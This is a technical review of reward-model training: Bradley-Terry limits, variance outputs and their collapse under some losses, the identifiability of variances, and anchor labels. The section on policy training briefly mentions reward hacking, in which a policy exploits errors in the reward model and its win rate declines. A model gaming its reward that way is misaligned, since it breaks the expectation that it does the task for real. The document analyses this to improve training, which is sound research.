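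The experiments used up to eight members, each starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, on four datasets. Three datasets had human raters, averaging between 3.5 and 7.6 per pair, and the fourth used ten existing reward models as raters. The benchmark was the lowest squared error possible for a single member that always picks the majority's choice. For A and B that error is 0.09, because the member predicts 1 and the majority's share is 0.7. On held-out prompts, two to four members were enough to beat this benchmark on every dataset, and the gains tapered off at around six.

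That benchmark understates what a single reward model can do, because it treats the model as a source of yes-or-no choices. A Bradley-Terry model trained on soft labels can report 0.7 for the pair A and B and have no error. The comparison shows that a few rankings together describe raters better than one ranking does, but not whether they also predict the shares better than one model's sigmoid probabilities. The stronger argument for the ensemble is that it can represent cycles like the one above and gives the developer several coherent policies to train.

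The ensemble's members also don't correspond to real groups of people. If raters split evenly over A and B, and also over C and D, the half that prefers A may be the half that prefers C or the half that prefers D. The shares for each pair are the same either way. For the same reason, an ensemble that matches the shares for every pair can still be wrong about how many people would rank a response first among ten. An even split among the members, like a score difference of 0, also doesn't show whether raters choose at random or have opposite tastes.

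### When the outcome is not a rater's choice

The probabilities discussed so far are probabilities that a rater prefers a response. Training with a proper loss on comparisons does not ensure that they are also accurate as probabilities that the response is correct or that an event will happen, although people often read them that way.

Thies and colleagues measured calibration on RewardBench 2, and their results illustrate the gap. They left out the benchmark's category of prompts with several correct answers, so each remaining prompt had four responses with exactly one marked correct. They turned each Bradley-Terry model's four scores into probabilities of being the best response, using the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to more than two options. They then pooled the predictions for all four positions, sorted them into ten equal-width bins, and computed the expected calibration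 error.

The assumption that the benchmark's answer behaves like a randomly drawn rater fails here. Suppose 70% of raters prefer the correct response to a well-written wrong one. A model that reports 0.7 for such pairs matches the raters' preferences, but it will look underconfident on a test that always marks the correct response as the winner. A model trained on majority labels might look better calibrated on the same test. Pooling the four positions is another weakness, because a model that gives every response a probability of 0.25 has zero calibration error.

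Another problem is that the formula in the paper's appendix divides each raw score by the sum of the four scores, whereas Plackett-Luce probabilities require the exponentials of Bradley-Terry scores. With the paper's formula, adding a constant to every score would change the measured calibration, even though it would not change the model's preference probabilities. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether Bradley-Terry training gives truthful preference probabilities.

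*Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more controlled experiment on how large an error a misreading can cause. The language model in this experiment predicts the outcome of an action instead of scoring responses. In a simulation, a robot arm pushes a small cube past an object that it must not touch. Each push ends in one of twelve events, depending on friction, delay and position errors that the model doesn't see. The researchers ran all 80 combinations of these hidden factors for every situation, so they knew the exact frequency of each event. After training on such frequencies, the model's estimates of the chance of an accident were off by only 2.4 percentage points on new layouts.

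They then continued training on comparisons in which a judge saw two candidate events and the event that actually occurred, and truthfully chose the candidate closer to the actual event. The Bradley-Terry loss modeled the chance that event i is chosen over event j as p(i) / (p(i) + p(j)), where p is the model's probability for each event. This training moved 33 to 43 percentage points of probability onto events that never occurred in the given situation.

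The event closer to what happened wins each comparison, so the assumption that events win in proportion to how often they happen fails. Suppose a cube stops on the left half the time and on the right half the time, but never in the middle. "Middle" beats "left" whenever the cube stops on the right, and beats "right" whenever it stops on the left. Each of the three events wins half its comparisons with each of the others. The Bradley-Terry loss is then lowest when all three events have a probability of one third, which predicts every win rate correctly but puts a third of the probability on an event that never happens.

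More data cannot correct this, because the error is in the optimum. Shi and colleagues calculated that optimum before training and found that it misplaced 37.9 points of probability on average, close to the trained model's result. The distortion was already 33 points with 16 comparisons per situation. It was still about 29 points when they removed four physically impossible events, and 34 to 37 points when they tested 252 combinations of hidden factors instead of 80.

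The comparisons contained enough information to recover the probabilities. In the cube example, "middle" loses to "left" only when the cube stops on the left. It loses half the time, so "left" has a probability of 0.5. The same reasoning gives 0.5 for "right", so "middle" has a probability of 0. In the experiment, training on the same comparisons with a loss that included the judge's rule left less than one percentage point of probability on events that never occurred. This method requires knowing exactly how the judge decides, which is realistic for a simulator but much less so for human raters.

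The experiment used one small language model and one task, but the argument about the optimum applies to reward models too. Bradley-Terry scores summarise how often a response wins under the rule that raters use. Shi and colleagues cite an earlier proof that, when preferences depend on something missing from the model's input, the scores can rank responses by their average chance of winning instead of their average value to people. For example, if 51% of raters slightly prefer A and 49% strongly prefer B, A gets the higher score.

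In the robot task, the robot was to push only if the predicted chance of an accident was below a cut-off, which the researchers had set before the comparison training. After that training, the model wrongly rejected about 13% of pushes, up from 1.7%. Choosing a new cut-off fixed this problem, but it required the true accident frequencies, which the comparisons were supposed to replace.

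## Adding a variance output: objectives that shrink it to zero and objectives that do not

A reward model with one score per response can't show whether raters choose at random or have opposite tastes. One remedy is to add a second output, so that the model describes each response with a normal distribution of scores. The first output is the mean, μ, and the second is s, the logarithm of the standard deviation. Predicting the logarithm keeps the variance, e^(2s), positive. *PRISM*, by Zhou, Cao and colleagues, describes each response with a mixture of normal distributions, whose variances help determine how much policy training relies on the reward.

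The variance output is a small addition to the network. Some losses train it to track the spread of the ratings, while others drive it towards zero regardless of the data, a failure known as variance collapse.

### Losses on sampled scores

Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, added a variance output to reward models with 8 billion parameters. The first version of their paper trained this architecture with three different losses, one of which applies the Bradley-Terry loss to randomly drawn scores. For each response in a comparison, training draws

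r = μ + e^s × α

where α is a random number from a standard normal distribution. The loss is then −log σ(z), where z is the preferred response's drawn score minus the rejected response's. Because the formula for r contains both μ and s, the gradient of the loss reaches both outputs.

The paper stated that the average gradient with respect to s is zero, which would leave the variance wherever it started. This is a mistake, as a short calculation that is not in the paper shows. For the preferred response, the slope of the loss with respect to s in a single draw is

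−(1 − σ(z)) × e^s × α

Since α averages zero, the whole expression would average zero if 1 − σ(z) did not depend on α. But a low draw for the preferred response makes z smaller and 1 − σ(z) larger, so low draws count for more than high ones, and their slopes are positive. Stein's lemma gives the exact size of the effect. For a standard normal α and a smooth function f, the average of α × f(α) equals the average of the derivative f′(α). Here f(α) is 1 − σ(z), and its derivative is −e^s × σ′(z), where σ′(z) = σ(z)(1 − σ(z)) is the slope of the sigmoid. The result is

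average slope with respect to s = e^(2s) × average of σ′(z)

This slope is always positive, and the same formula holds for the rejected response. Gradient descent moves against the slope, so each comparison on average lowers the reported variance of both responses.

The objective shrinks the variance whichever response is labeled as preferred, because the sigmoid has the same slope at z and −z, so reversing the label leaves the formula unchanged. A pair that splits raters evenly therefore loses its variance just as a unanimous pair does. Suppose seven of ten raters prefer response A to response B, and the model's mean reward for A is 0.85 higher than for B. With no variance, the expected loss is 0.61, the lowest possible. With a standard deviation of 1 for each response, it rises to 0.80.

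Lou and colleagues revised the paper in February 2025. The revised version proposes only the two losses that train on ratings, so it omits the statement about the gradient and the loss that statement described.

One of the remaining two also uses a drawn score. It takes the squared difference between the draw and the rating R, which averages

(μ − R)² + e^(2s)

This loss is squared error plus the variance, the same improper sum as the predictive model choice criterion, so reporting zero variance minimizes it. In an appendix, Lou and colleagues show that this loss always lowers the variance, and report observing standard deviations of around 0.01 as training went on.

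They suggest that the remaining variance indicates how familiar the model is with the input. This is plausible because the slope with respect to s is 2e^(2s) whatever the rating, so the variance should fall furthest for responses that resemble a lot of the training data. But the remaining variance also depends on the starting value, the learning rate and the length of training, and more training would shrink it further. It could perhaps be used to rank responses by familiarity, but it doesn't measure how much raters disagree.

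The last loss is the Gaussian likelihood loss on ratings, also called the Gaussian log score. It can raise or lower the variance, and it does not sample scores. The table compares the three losses.

| Loss | Average slope with respect to s | Where training takes the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry loss on sampled scores | e^(2s) × average of σ′(z) | Towards 0 |
| Squared error on a sampled score | 2e^(2s) | Towards 0 |
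| Gaussian likelihood loss on ratings | 1 − (average squared error of μ) / e^(2s) | The average squared error of μ |

If the mean is right, the average squared error is the variance of the ratings. Lou and colleagues found that this loss kept the variance at a reasonable size for every attribute, although likelihood training on ratings can fail in other ways.

### Better rankings with a collapsed variance

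Measuring accuracy does not reveal the collapse, and models with collapsed variance may even score higher. Lou and colleagues trained the same architecture, starting from two existing reward models, on HelpSteer2, a dataset in which annotators rated responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They tested the trained models on RewardBench, an accuracy benchmark of 2,985 pairs.

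| Training | RewardBench score, first starting model | RewardBench score, second starting model |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 92.5 | 84.4 |
| Single output, no variance | 92.0 | 88.3 |
| Squared error on sampled scores | 92.9 | 89.9 |
| Gaussian likelihood loss | 91.7 | 87.6 |

The loss that shrinks the variance to zero produced the best rankings both times, so a developer who chooses between these models by their benchmark scores will pick the one with the meaningless variance. Lou and colleagues suggest that random draws during training make the model more robust, and that a likelihood loss helps less on HelpSteer2 because that dataset was carefully prepared.

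According to its page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, the publicly released model was trained by regression on sampled scores, the method that shrinks the variance. The page also promotes using uncertainty estimates to select reliable rewards, but the revised paper's experiments on uncertainty used models trained with the likelihood loss, so they did not test this model's variance output. The model may still serve people who want only its scores. The page recorded about 62,000 downloads in one month in mid-2026.

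### What the likelihood-trained variance predicted

Experiments with the likelihood loss show that its variance is useful for some purposes. In one, Lou and colleagues took 2,000 prompts from a held-out set and discarded responses whose reported variance was above a threshold. The reward model ranked the remaining responses more accurately, which is evidence that the variance carries some information about the model's errors. It does not show that the variance is the right size, since multiplying every variance by ten would not change which responses have the highest variance.

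Another experiment found much wider reported distributions for unfamiliar prompts than for familiar ones, but the evidence is thin. The appendix to the first version lists three unfamiliar prompts, all multiplications such as 233 × 6124, and three familiar examples, which came from the training data and had consistent scores. A model should report a small variance for training examples with consistent scores, so the narrow distributions on the familiar examples are unsurprising. The answers to all three multiplications are correct, so raters who checked them would have had little reason to disagree about correctness, and a large variance there can't be an honest report of such disagreement. It may be a useful sign of ignorance, but the likelihood loss does nothing to ensure that a model reports a large variance on inputs unlike its training data.

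The variance also helped in policy training. In one method, the policy writes several responses to each of 8,000 prompts, the reward model ranks them, and the policy trains on pairs of them. The policy did badly, and could even deteriorate, when it trained on all the pairs. When it trained on only the half with the lowest uncertainty, it did better than a policy trained with a closely matched reward model. In reinforcement learning, the policy beat its starting point in 60.2% of comparisons when it used every reward as given, and did better when training penalised responses with a variance above a threshold. A language model judged these comparisons.

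The best threshold that Lou and colleagues tried was 50. Their variance is the sum over the rated attributes. A rating on a five-point scale has a variance of at most 4, when half the raters choose each end, so five such ratings have a total variance of at most 20. If the ratings kept their original scale, a penalty that starts at 50 affects only responses whose reported variance is larger than any possible disagreement among raters. The penalty may have worked because it penalized responses far from the training data, not because the variance described people's tastes.

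### Averaging before the log

The collapse under the sampled Bradley-Terry loss is not a necessary result of training on comparisons. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, use the same two outputs and the same sigmoid, but change the order of two operations. Let m be the mean score of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, and let v be the sum of their variances. The difference between two drawn scores, z, then follows a normal distribution with mean m and variance v. The two losses are

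average after the log: average of [−log σ(z)]

average before the log: −log [average of σ(z)]

The loss that averages after the log scores each draw against the label as a separate forecast, whereas averaging before the log combines all the draws into one preference probability and scores only that.

The logarithm is concave, so by Jensen's inequality the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. Averaging after the log therefore gives a loss at least as large as averaging before it, and the two are equal only when v is zero. The gap acts as a penalty on variance. The table shows both losses for a model that ranks the two responses correctly (m = 2) or incorrectly (m = −2).

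| Mean difference, m | Total variance, v | Probability given to the rater's choice | Loss, average before the log | Loss, average after the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| −2 | 0 | 0.12 | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| −2 | 8 | 0.27 | 1.29 | 2.57 |

In the last column, variance raises the loss whether the model is right or wrong. When the average is taken first, variance raises the loss if the model is right but lowers it if the model is wrong. Sun and colleagues explain this by the shape of the sigmoid, which curves downwards to the right of zero and upwards to the left. The normal distribution of z usually covers both sides of zero, but the result still holds because the sigmoid is symmetrical about its midpoint, so more variance always moves the averaged probability closer to one half. Variance therefore falls on training pairs that the model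 orders correctly and rises on those it orders wrongly.

When several raters judge the same pair, the two effects balance. Suppose the model's means for A and B differ by 2 and the variances are close to zero. The model then gives A a 0.88 probability of being preferred, although only seven raters in ten prefer it. The seven votes for A push the variance down and the three for B push it up. The three have the larger combined effect because the loss is much steeper where the model gave the outcome a low probability. If the means stay fixed, the variance rises until the averaged probability is 0.7, which takes a total variance of about 11.5. The loss is an ordinary log loss on the averaged probability, so it is strictly proper for the preference probability.

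It doesn't follow that the variance itself is honest. The integral has no simple exact formula, but a common approximation is

average of σ(z) ≈ σ(m / √(1 + πv/8))

With m = 2 and v = 8, the square root is about 2.04 and the probability about 0.73. A mean difference of 0.98 with no variance also gives about 0.73. Both reports give the same loss, so a comparison between these two responses cannot favour either report. For A and B, the model could reach 0.7 by raising the variance to 11.5 or by lowering the mean difference to 0.85. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* uses a related formula that divides the mean difference by the combined standard deviation, so doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

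When a dataset has only one vote per pair, as most do, a model large enough to fit every vote orders all its training pairs correctly. Every pair then pushes the variance down, so overfitting can shrink the variance under this loss too, even where new raters would disagree.

Sun and colleagues estimate the average of σ(z) from random draws of z, and the number of draws matters. With a single draw, averaging before the log is the same as averaging after it, so training shrinks the variance to zero. With K draws, the loss still penalizes variance, but the penalty shrinks in proportion to 1/K. For m = 2 and v = 8, the penalty adds about 0.01 to the expected loss with ten draws and 0.0001 with a thousand. A developer who uses this loss should draw many values or calculate the integral numerically, which takes little compute because z is a single number.

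### Uncertainty as overlap

Sun and colleagues do not use the standard deviation as their measure of uncertainty. They argue that a response with a wide distribution is still easy to place if its mean is far from everyone else's. Instead, they measure how much its distribution overlaps with those of other responses, using the Bhattacharyya coefficient, which is 1 for identical distributions and close to 0 for distributions that barely touch. For two normal distributions with means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, it is

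√(2σ₁σ₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂²)) × exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (4(σ₁² + σ₂²)))

A response's uncertainty is its average overlap with a large number of other responses. It depends on the means as well as the standard deviations. The next table shows the overlap between a response and one other response whose standard deviation is 1.

| Distance between the means | Overlap if the response's standard deviation is 1 | Overlap if it is 2 |
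|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| 8 | 0.0003 | 0.04 |

Doubling the standard deviation raises the overlap when the means are far apart, but lowers it when they are equal. Moving the mean from 0 to 4 changes the overlap more than doubling the standard deviation does. One advantage of the overlap is that it stays the same when all means and standard deviations are multiplied by the same number. But it is a measure of rank, of how easily one might confuse this response's score with others, and a reader can't recover the variance from it.

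This complicates the two tests of uncertainty in the paper. Sun and colleagues trained reward models from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on four public preference datasets. For the first test, they reversed a share of the training labels. The overlap between the two responses' score distributions rose as the share approached one half, then fell as the reversed preference became the consistent one. The uncertainty from an ensemble of five Bradley-Terry models, and from an earlier model with several variance outputs, did not follow this pattern. A measure of rater disagreement should follow it, but a model with a fixed variance would too. If raters otherwise agree, the best Bradley-Terry score difference is 2.2 when 10% of labels are reversed, 0.85 at 30% and 0 at 50%. With every standard deviation fixed at 1, the corresponding overlaps are 0.55, 0.91 and 1. The test therefore confirms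 that the scores move closer together as the labels become noisier, which also happens under the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. The ensemble is also a weak comparison here, because disagreement among its members is meant to indicate limited data, not noisy labels.

The second test used prompts from unfamiliar domains. The average overlap was 0.031 on ordinary chat prompts and between 0.046 and 0.065 on five specialised datasets, which covered mathematics, law, Chinese and Japanese. The ensemble and the earlier model reported similar uncertainty on all the datasets. Overlap was higher on the unfamiliar domains, as it should be, but it was small throughout. If the means followed a normal distribution and all responses had the same standard deviation, an average overlap of 0.031 would imply that the means were spread about 46 times as widely as a single response's distribution. Halving the spread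 of the means, with no change in any reported variance, would raise the overlap to about 0.06. Responses within one specialised subject may receive more similar scores than a mixture of good and bad chat responses. Average standard deviations for each dataset would distinguish this explanation from a real increase in the reported variance.

The new loss did not make the reward model worse at ranking. On RewardBench, its accuracy was 84.2% and its log loss 0.468, compared with 82.9% and 0.492 for a single Bradley-Terry model and 84.8% and 0.466 for the average of five. On the benchmark's hard chat questions, its accuracy was 50.2%, about chance, but its scores were overconfident. Its log loss there was 1.02, and reporting 0.5 for every pair would have given 0.69. Sun and colleagues present these figures as a test of the rewards without the uncertainty, so the figures do not show whether using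 the variance would have brought the probabilities closer to 0.5.

The strongest results come from policy training. Sun and colleagues compared each new response with the policy's earlier responses and subtracted ten times the overlap from its reward. A language model judged the policy's responses against those of GPT-4o. With the ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model, the win rate peaked at 49.1% after 640 training steps and then declined, a typical sign of reward hacking. With the overlap penalty, it peaked at 54.7% after 960 steps. The ensemble and the earlier variance model also delayed the decline, to about step 900, but did not improve the win rate.

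In a further run without the penalty, the new reward model did about as well as the Bradley-Terry model, so learning a variance was not enough to help the policy. In another run, which used the standard deviation as the penalty instead of the overlap, the policy improved for fewer steps and reached a lower win rate. At least some of the benefit therefore came from how the overlap uses the means. This also calls for caution, because a response with an exceptionally high score overlaps little with the others and receives almost no penalty, even if the policy got that score by exploiting an error in the reward model.

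## Why comparisons leave the variance open, and which extra labels settle it

A proper loss on comparisons can fix the preference probability for a pair of responses, but many combinations of means and variances give the same probability. However many raters vote, a reward model's variances are not identifiable from comparisons alone, meaning that other values would fit the same labels equally well. To identify them, the developer needs further assumptions or another kind of label.

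### Shifting and stretching the scores

In a Gaussian reward model, each response has a mean score μ and a standard deviation s. If the scores of two responses vary independently, the preference probability is the chance that A's score is the higher one:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

Here Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. The formula goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, whose *A Law of Comparative Judgment* describes a single observer who judges each pair many times. The spread there was variation within one person, whereas in reward models it usually stands for differences between people. Thurstone distinguished five cases with different assumptions. His *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli* compares Case III, which lets the spread differ between items, with Case V, which makes it equal for all of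 them. A reward model with a variance output resembles Case III, and a Bradley-Terry model resembles Case V.

If response A is preferred to response B with probability 0.7, the fraction inside the brackets must be 0.52. A mean difference of 0.74 gives this value if both standard deviations are 1, and so does a difference of 7.4 if both are 10. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, by Fang, Han and colleagues, proves more generally that preference probabilities stay the same when one constant is added to all means, or when all means and standard deviations are multiplied by one positive factor. The Bradley-Terry model leaves only the constant undetermined, because it fixes the spread of the noise in advance.

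Raters compare responses to the same prompt, so the constant and the factor cancel even if they differ from prompt to prompt. Suppose a model reports standard deviations of about 1 for answers to an algebra question and about 10 for poems about autumn. Dividing every mean and standard deviation for the poem prompt by 100 reverses which prompt people seem to disagree about more, without changing the probability of any comparison a rater could make. Comparisons therefore give no basis for ranking prompts by variance or for applying one variance threshold to all of them, and a penalty based on the standard deviation may have a different strength on every prompt.

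A neural network shares parameters across prompts, so it does not set these factors freely for each one. Its starting values and regularisation also favour some scales over others. The variances it reports may therefore look consistent, but that consistency comes from the network and cannot be confirmed with comparisons.

### How many responses would be enough

Shifting or stretching the reward scale within one prompt doesn't change the ratio between two responses' standard deviations. Whether comparisons can determine these ratios depends on the number of responses, because each response adds two unknowns, its mean and its standard deviation, and each pair of responses supplies one equation. Two of the unknowns can be set arbitrarily by choosing the shift and the stretch.

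| Responses to the prompt | Means and standard deviations | Left to determine | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 8 | 6 | 6 |

With two responses, the variance could belong entirely to A or entirely to B. Comparisons among three responses still give one equation too few to determine the variances. Four responses give enough equations, but these may not have a unique solution. For example, if all four means are equal, every preference probability is 0.5 whatever the standard deviations are.

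Even when the means differ, comparisons among four responses may be enough to determine the variances only in theory. In one version, responses W, X, Y and Z, ordered from worst to best, have means of 0, 1, 2 and 3, and all their variances are 1. In another, their means are 0, 0.8, 1.8 and 3, and their variances are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6.

| Comparison | Probability with equal variances | Probability with rising variances |
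|---|---|---|
| X over W | 0.760 | 0.767 |
| Y over X | 0.760 | 0.760 |
| Z over Y | 0.760 | 0.763 |
| Y over W | 0.921 | 0.923 |
| Z over X | 0.921 | 0.922 |
| Z over W | 0.983 | 0.983 |

In the second version, the best response has four times the variance of the worst, but every probability changes by less than one percentage point. It would take roughly ten thousand votes on each of the six pairs to tell the two versions apart. A steady rise in variance from worse to better responses affects comparisons in almost the same way as a small change in the spacing of the means, and a steady fall is just as hard to detect.

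These calculations assume that scores vary independently, but some raters are more generous than others. If each rater adds a personal constant to every score, and the constants have a variance of 2, a response whose scores would otherwise have a variance of 1 now has a variance of 3. The constant cancels whenever a rater compares two responses, so no number of responses or votes would reveal it. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) notes that in models of this type, many sets of variances and covariances fit equally well, and comparisons can identify only the variances of score differences. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012), a review of the statistical literature, concludes that such models need restrictions on the covariances.

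Attention creates a similar problem. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) models the log-odds of a rater's choice as a default tendency plus the true difference in value multiplied by the rater's attention. Since choices depend on the product, a nearly even vote may mean that two responses are about equally good, or that they differ greatly in a way raters seldom notice, such as a subtle error in a long proof. In data from a perceptual task, Xing found that response times carry information about the size of the difference that single choices lack. Recording how long raters take may therefore be an easy way to help distinguish the two cases.

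### Distributional preference learning

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) introduced the mean-and-variance reward model to detect hidden context, its term for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the model's input. In the paper's example, the hidden context is income. A college-admissions chatbot learns to leave out a grant for low-income students because most raters have high incomes and prefer not to read about it.

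Bradley-Terry scores can then rank responses by their average chance of winning instead of their average value, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons. For example, suppose one response is worth 0 to everyone, and a second is worth 3 to half the raters and −1 to the rest, so its average is 1. If the second were instead worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest, its average would be −1, but raters would still split evenly between the two responses. A Gaussian model can fit an even split only by giving both responses the same mean, which is wrong in both cases, so here even the means depend on the assumption of a bell curve.

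Siththaranjan and colleagues train their mean-and-variance model by minimising the negative logarithm of the Gaussian formula above. They also propose a categorical model, which gives each response a probability for each of ten evenly spaced values between 0 and 1 and counts ties as half a win. It still assumes the even spacing, though not a bell curve, because comparisons depend only on the order of the ten values. For stability, they also added a small training bonus for spread-out distributions, which influences the width of a distribution where comparisons leave it open.

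They tested both models on a public dataset in which raters judged half the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. Because the criterion could be inferred from the prompts, they had the language model GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. They first used the reported variance to detect this mixture. They computed r², the variance of the means across responses divided by the sum of that variance and the average reported variance. For the mean-and-variance model, r² was 0.89 on helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 on harmlessness labels alone and 0.53 on the mixture. For the categorical model, it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41.

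The drop is in the right direction, but the r² values mean little because r² pools responses to different prompts. If the means have a variance of 1 and the average reported variance is also 1, r² is 0.5. Adding a different constant to each prompt's means, with the constants unrelated to the means and having a variance of 2 across prompts, raises r² to 0.75 without changing any preference probability. Computing r² within each prompt and then averaging would remove this problem.

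The second use was to score responses cautiously. The researchers took 187 prompts designed to make a chatbot misbehave, each with one safe and one harmful response. They counted how often each model scored the harmful response higher, first using the mean and then the 1% quantile.

| Model trained on the mixture | Harmful response wins, by mean | Harmful response wins, by 1% quantile | Helpfulness accuracy, by mean | Helpfulness accuracy, by 1% quantile |
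|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | 25.1% | – | 68.2% | – |
| Mean and variance | 30.5% | 20.3% | 68.4% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | 32.1% | 13.4% | 66.2% | 66.2% |

Shifting and stretching cannot affect the Gaussian model's result, because both responses belong to the same prompt and their quantiles move together. The result does depend on how the model divides the variance between the two responses. Suppose A is preferred to B with probability 0.7 and their total variance is 1, so A's mean is 0.52 higher. If all the variance belongs to A, its 1% quantile is 1.8 below B's, and B ranks higher. If all the variance belongs to B, A's quantile is 2.85 above B's, and A ranks higher. Both versions fit a single comparison equally well. The quantile probably helped because the network had seen similar harmful responses win and lose in many other pairs.

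### Two thresholds per response

Fang and colleagues supply the missing information with anchor labels. For each response, one label records whether its score clears a low threshold, τ₁, and another whether it clears a high threshold, τ₂. Together they sort responses into bad, normal and good. Under the Gaussian model, the chances of clearing the two thresholds are

q₁ = Φ((μ − τ₁) / s) and q₂ = Φ((μ − τ₂) / s)

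If z₁ and z₂ are the values at which Φ equals q₁ and q₂, these two equations have exactly one solution:

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and μ = τ₁ + s × z₁

The table applies the solution to two responses, with thresholds at 2 and 4.

| Share that clears 2 | Share that clears 4 | z₁ | z₂ | Standard deviation | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84% | 31% | 1 | −0.5 | 1.33 | 3.33 |
| 98% | 16% | 2 | −1 | 0.67 | 3.33 |

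The two responses have the same mean score, but raters differ twice as much over the first. One threshold would not have been enough to show this, because stretching all scores away from it changes neither the share of scores above it nor the result of any comparison. Two thresholds also make variances comparable across prompts, but only if raters use the same standard of "good" for algebra as for poems.

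The training loss combines both kinds of label:

loss = preference loss + λ × anchor loss

The preference loss is the log loss on soft labels, using the probability from the Gaussian formula. The anchor loss is the log loss on the three categories, with probabilities 1 − q₁ for bad, q₁ − q₂ for normal and q₂ for good. The language-model experiments used a weight of λ = 0.1. If scores are normally distributed and independent, and the same population of raters supplies both kinds of label, the true means and standard deviations minimise both terms, so the loss rewards an honest variance.

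A generous rater scores both responses higher, which violates the independence assumption. In the earlier example, anchor labels from many raters would show a variance of 3 for each response, but the difference between two responses has a variance of only 2. If the means differ by 1, raters prefer the better response with probability 0.76, while the Gaussian formula with the anchors' variances gives 0.66. No choice of variances can then fit both the anchor labels and the comparisons.

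Fang and colleagues also bound the estimation error. The bound has a separate term for each dataset, so extra comparisons cannot make up for too few anchor labels. The placement of the thresholds also matters, because two thresholds close together give nearly the same label, and extreme thresholds give almost every response the same label.

### What the anchors improved

Fang and colleagues tested the method under ideal conditions in a simulation. They generated artificial responses with known means and standard deviations, and set each response's anchor labels using a random draw of its own score. The two-anchor model recovered both the means and the standard deviations, and it clearly outperformed the plain Gaussian model even when 40% of the anchor labels were wrong.

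They then used four public datasets. In MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, the votes came from people; in PersonalLLM, they came from ten existing reward models. They discarded pairs whose votes split evenly, which removed some of the most divisive pairs. The anchor labels came either from a reward model called Skywork or from one of two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which marked each response on six qualities. The table shows results on the RewardBench benchmark for reward models with 1 billion parameters. Each cell gives the accuracy and then the Brier score, which would be 0.25 for a model that always outputs 0.5.

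| Training | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | HelpSteer3 | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, soft labels | 44.7%, 0.264 | 72.2%, 0.204 | 69.1%, 0.222 | 71.3%, 0.239 |
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 58.6%, 0.310 | 73.5%, 0.198 | 64.8%, 0.252 | 68.6%, 0.270 |
| Plain Gaussian | 48.1%, 0.264 | 68.7%, 0.219 | 65.7%, 0.237 | 70.6%, 0.236 |
| Two anchors, Skywork | 67.0%, 0.216 | 74.9%, 0.200 | 71.6%, 0.205 | 71.7%, 0.210 |
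| Two anchors, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 55.6%, 0.240 | 73.5%, 0.206 | 70.0%, 0.220 | 71.7%, 0.216 |
| Two anchors, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58.6%, 0.241 | 72.7%, 0.198 | 71.5%, 0.202 | 70.3%, 0.223 |

A variance output without anchors brought no consistent benefit. Models with anchors usually did better, most clearly on MultiPref. The anchors helped larger models less. On HelpSteer2, the plain Gaussian model with 8 billion parameters scored 88.2%, with a Brier score of 0.119, better on both measures than two of the three anchor models. On PPE-Preference, a benchmark of human preferences, every 8-billion-parameter model scored between 59.9% and 61.8%.

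Better rankings are weak evidence for better variances, because the anchor labels also carry information about quality. Skywork alone scores 93.1% on RewardBench, far above any model in the table, so a small model could improve by learning to imitate Skywork. The experiments don't include a control model with one score per response and a fixed spread, trained on the same anchor labels, so they can't separate this effect from the effect of better variances. Imitation doesn't explain everything, however, since an 8-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref with DeepSeek-V4-Flash's anchors reached 83.1%, slightly above that judge's own 81.7%.

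Anchors did change the reported variances. In the plain Gaussian model, a response's mean and standard deviation were strongly correlated, and anchors weakened that correlation. The example with W, X, Y and Z shows that such a correlation can arise without any basis in the votes, because a variance that rises or falls with the mean has little effect on comparisons. The weaker correlation is therefore a good sign, but it does not show that the new variances are right. HelpSteer2's annotators also rated individual responses, so comparing the reported variances with the spread of those ratings would be a more direct test.

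The policy experiments used reward models with 3 billion parameters trained on MultiPref, and a separate reward model, UltraRM-13b, judged the results on 500 prompts. In best-of-N sampling with up to 64 responses, the two-anchor models selected better responses than all the alternatives. Choosing by a lower quantile instead of the mean improved selection further, so the variance evidently helped to avoid bad choices. In reinforcement learning, policies trained with the plain Gaussian model or with majority labels soon deteriorated, while those trained with the two-anchor models did not. These results support the method, although UltraRM-13b may favor similar responses to the models that supplied the anchors.

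### Whose disagreement the variance describes

In the simulation, anchor labels varied because the scores varied. In the real experiments, Skywork scored each response once, and Fang and colleagues split the scores at the 25th and 75th percentiles, so each response has one fixed label. A response scored in the top quarter counts as good, however much people disagree about it.

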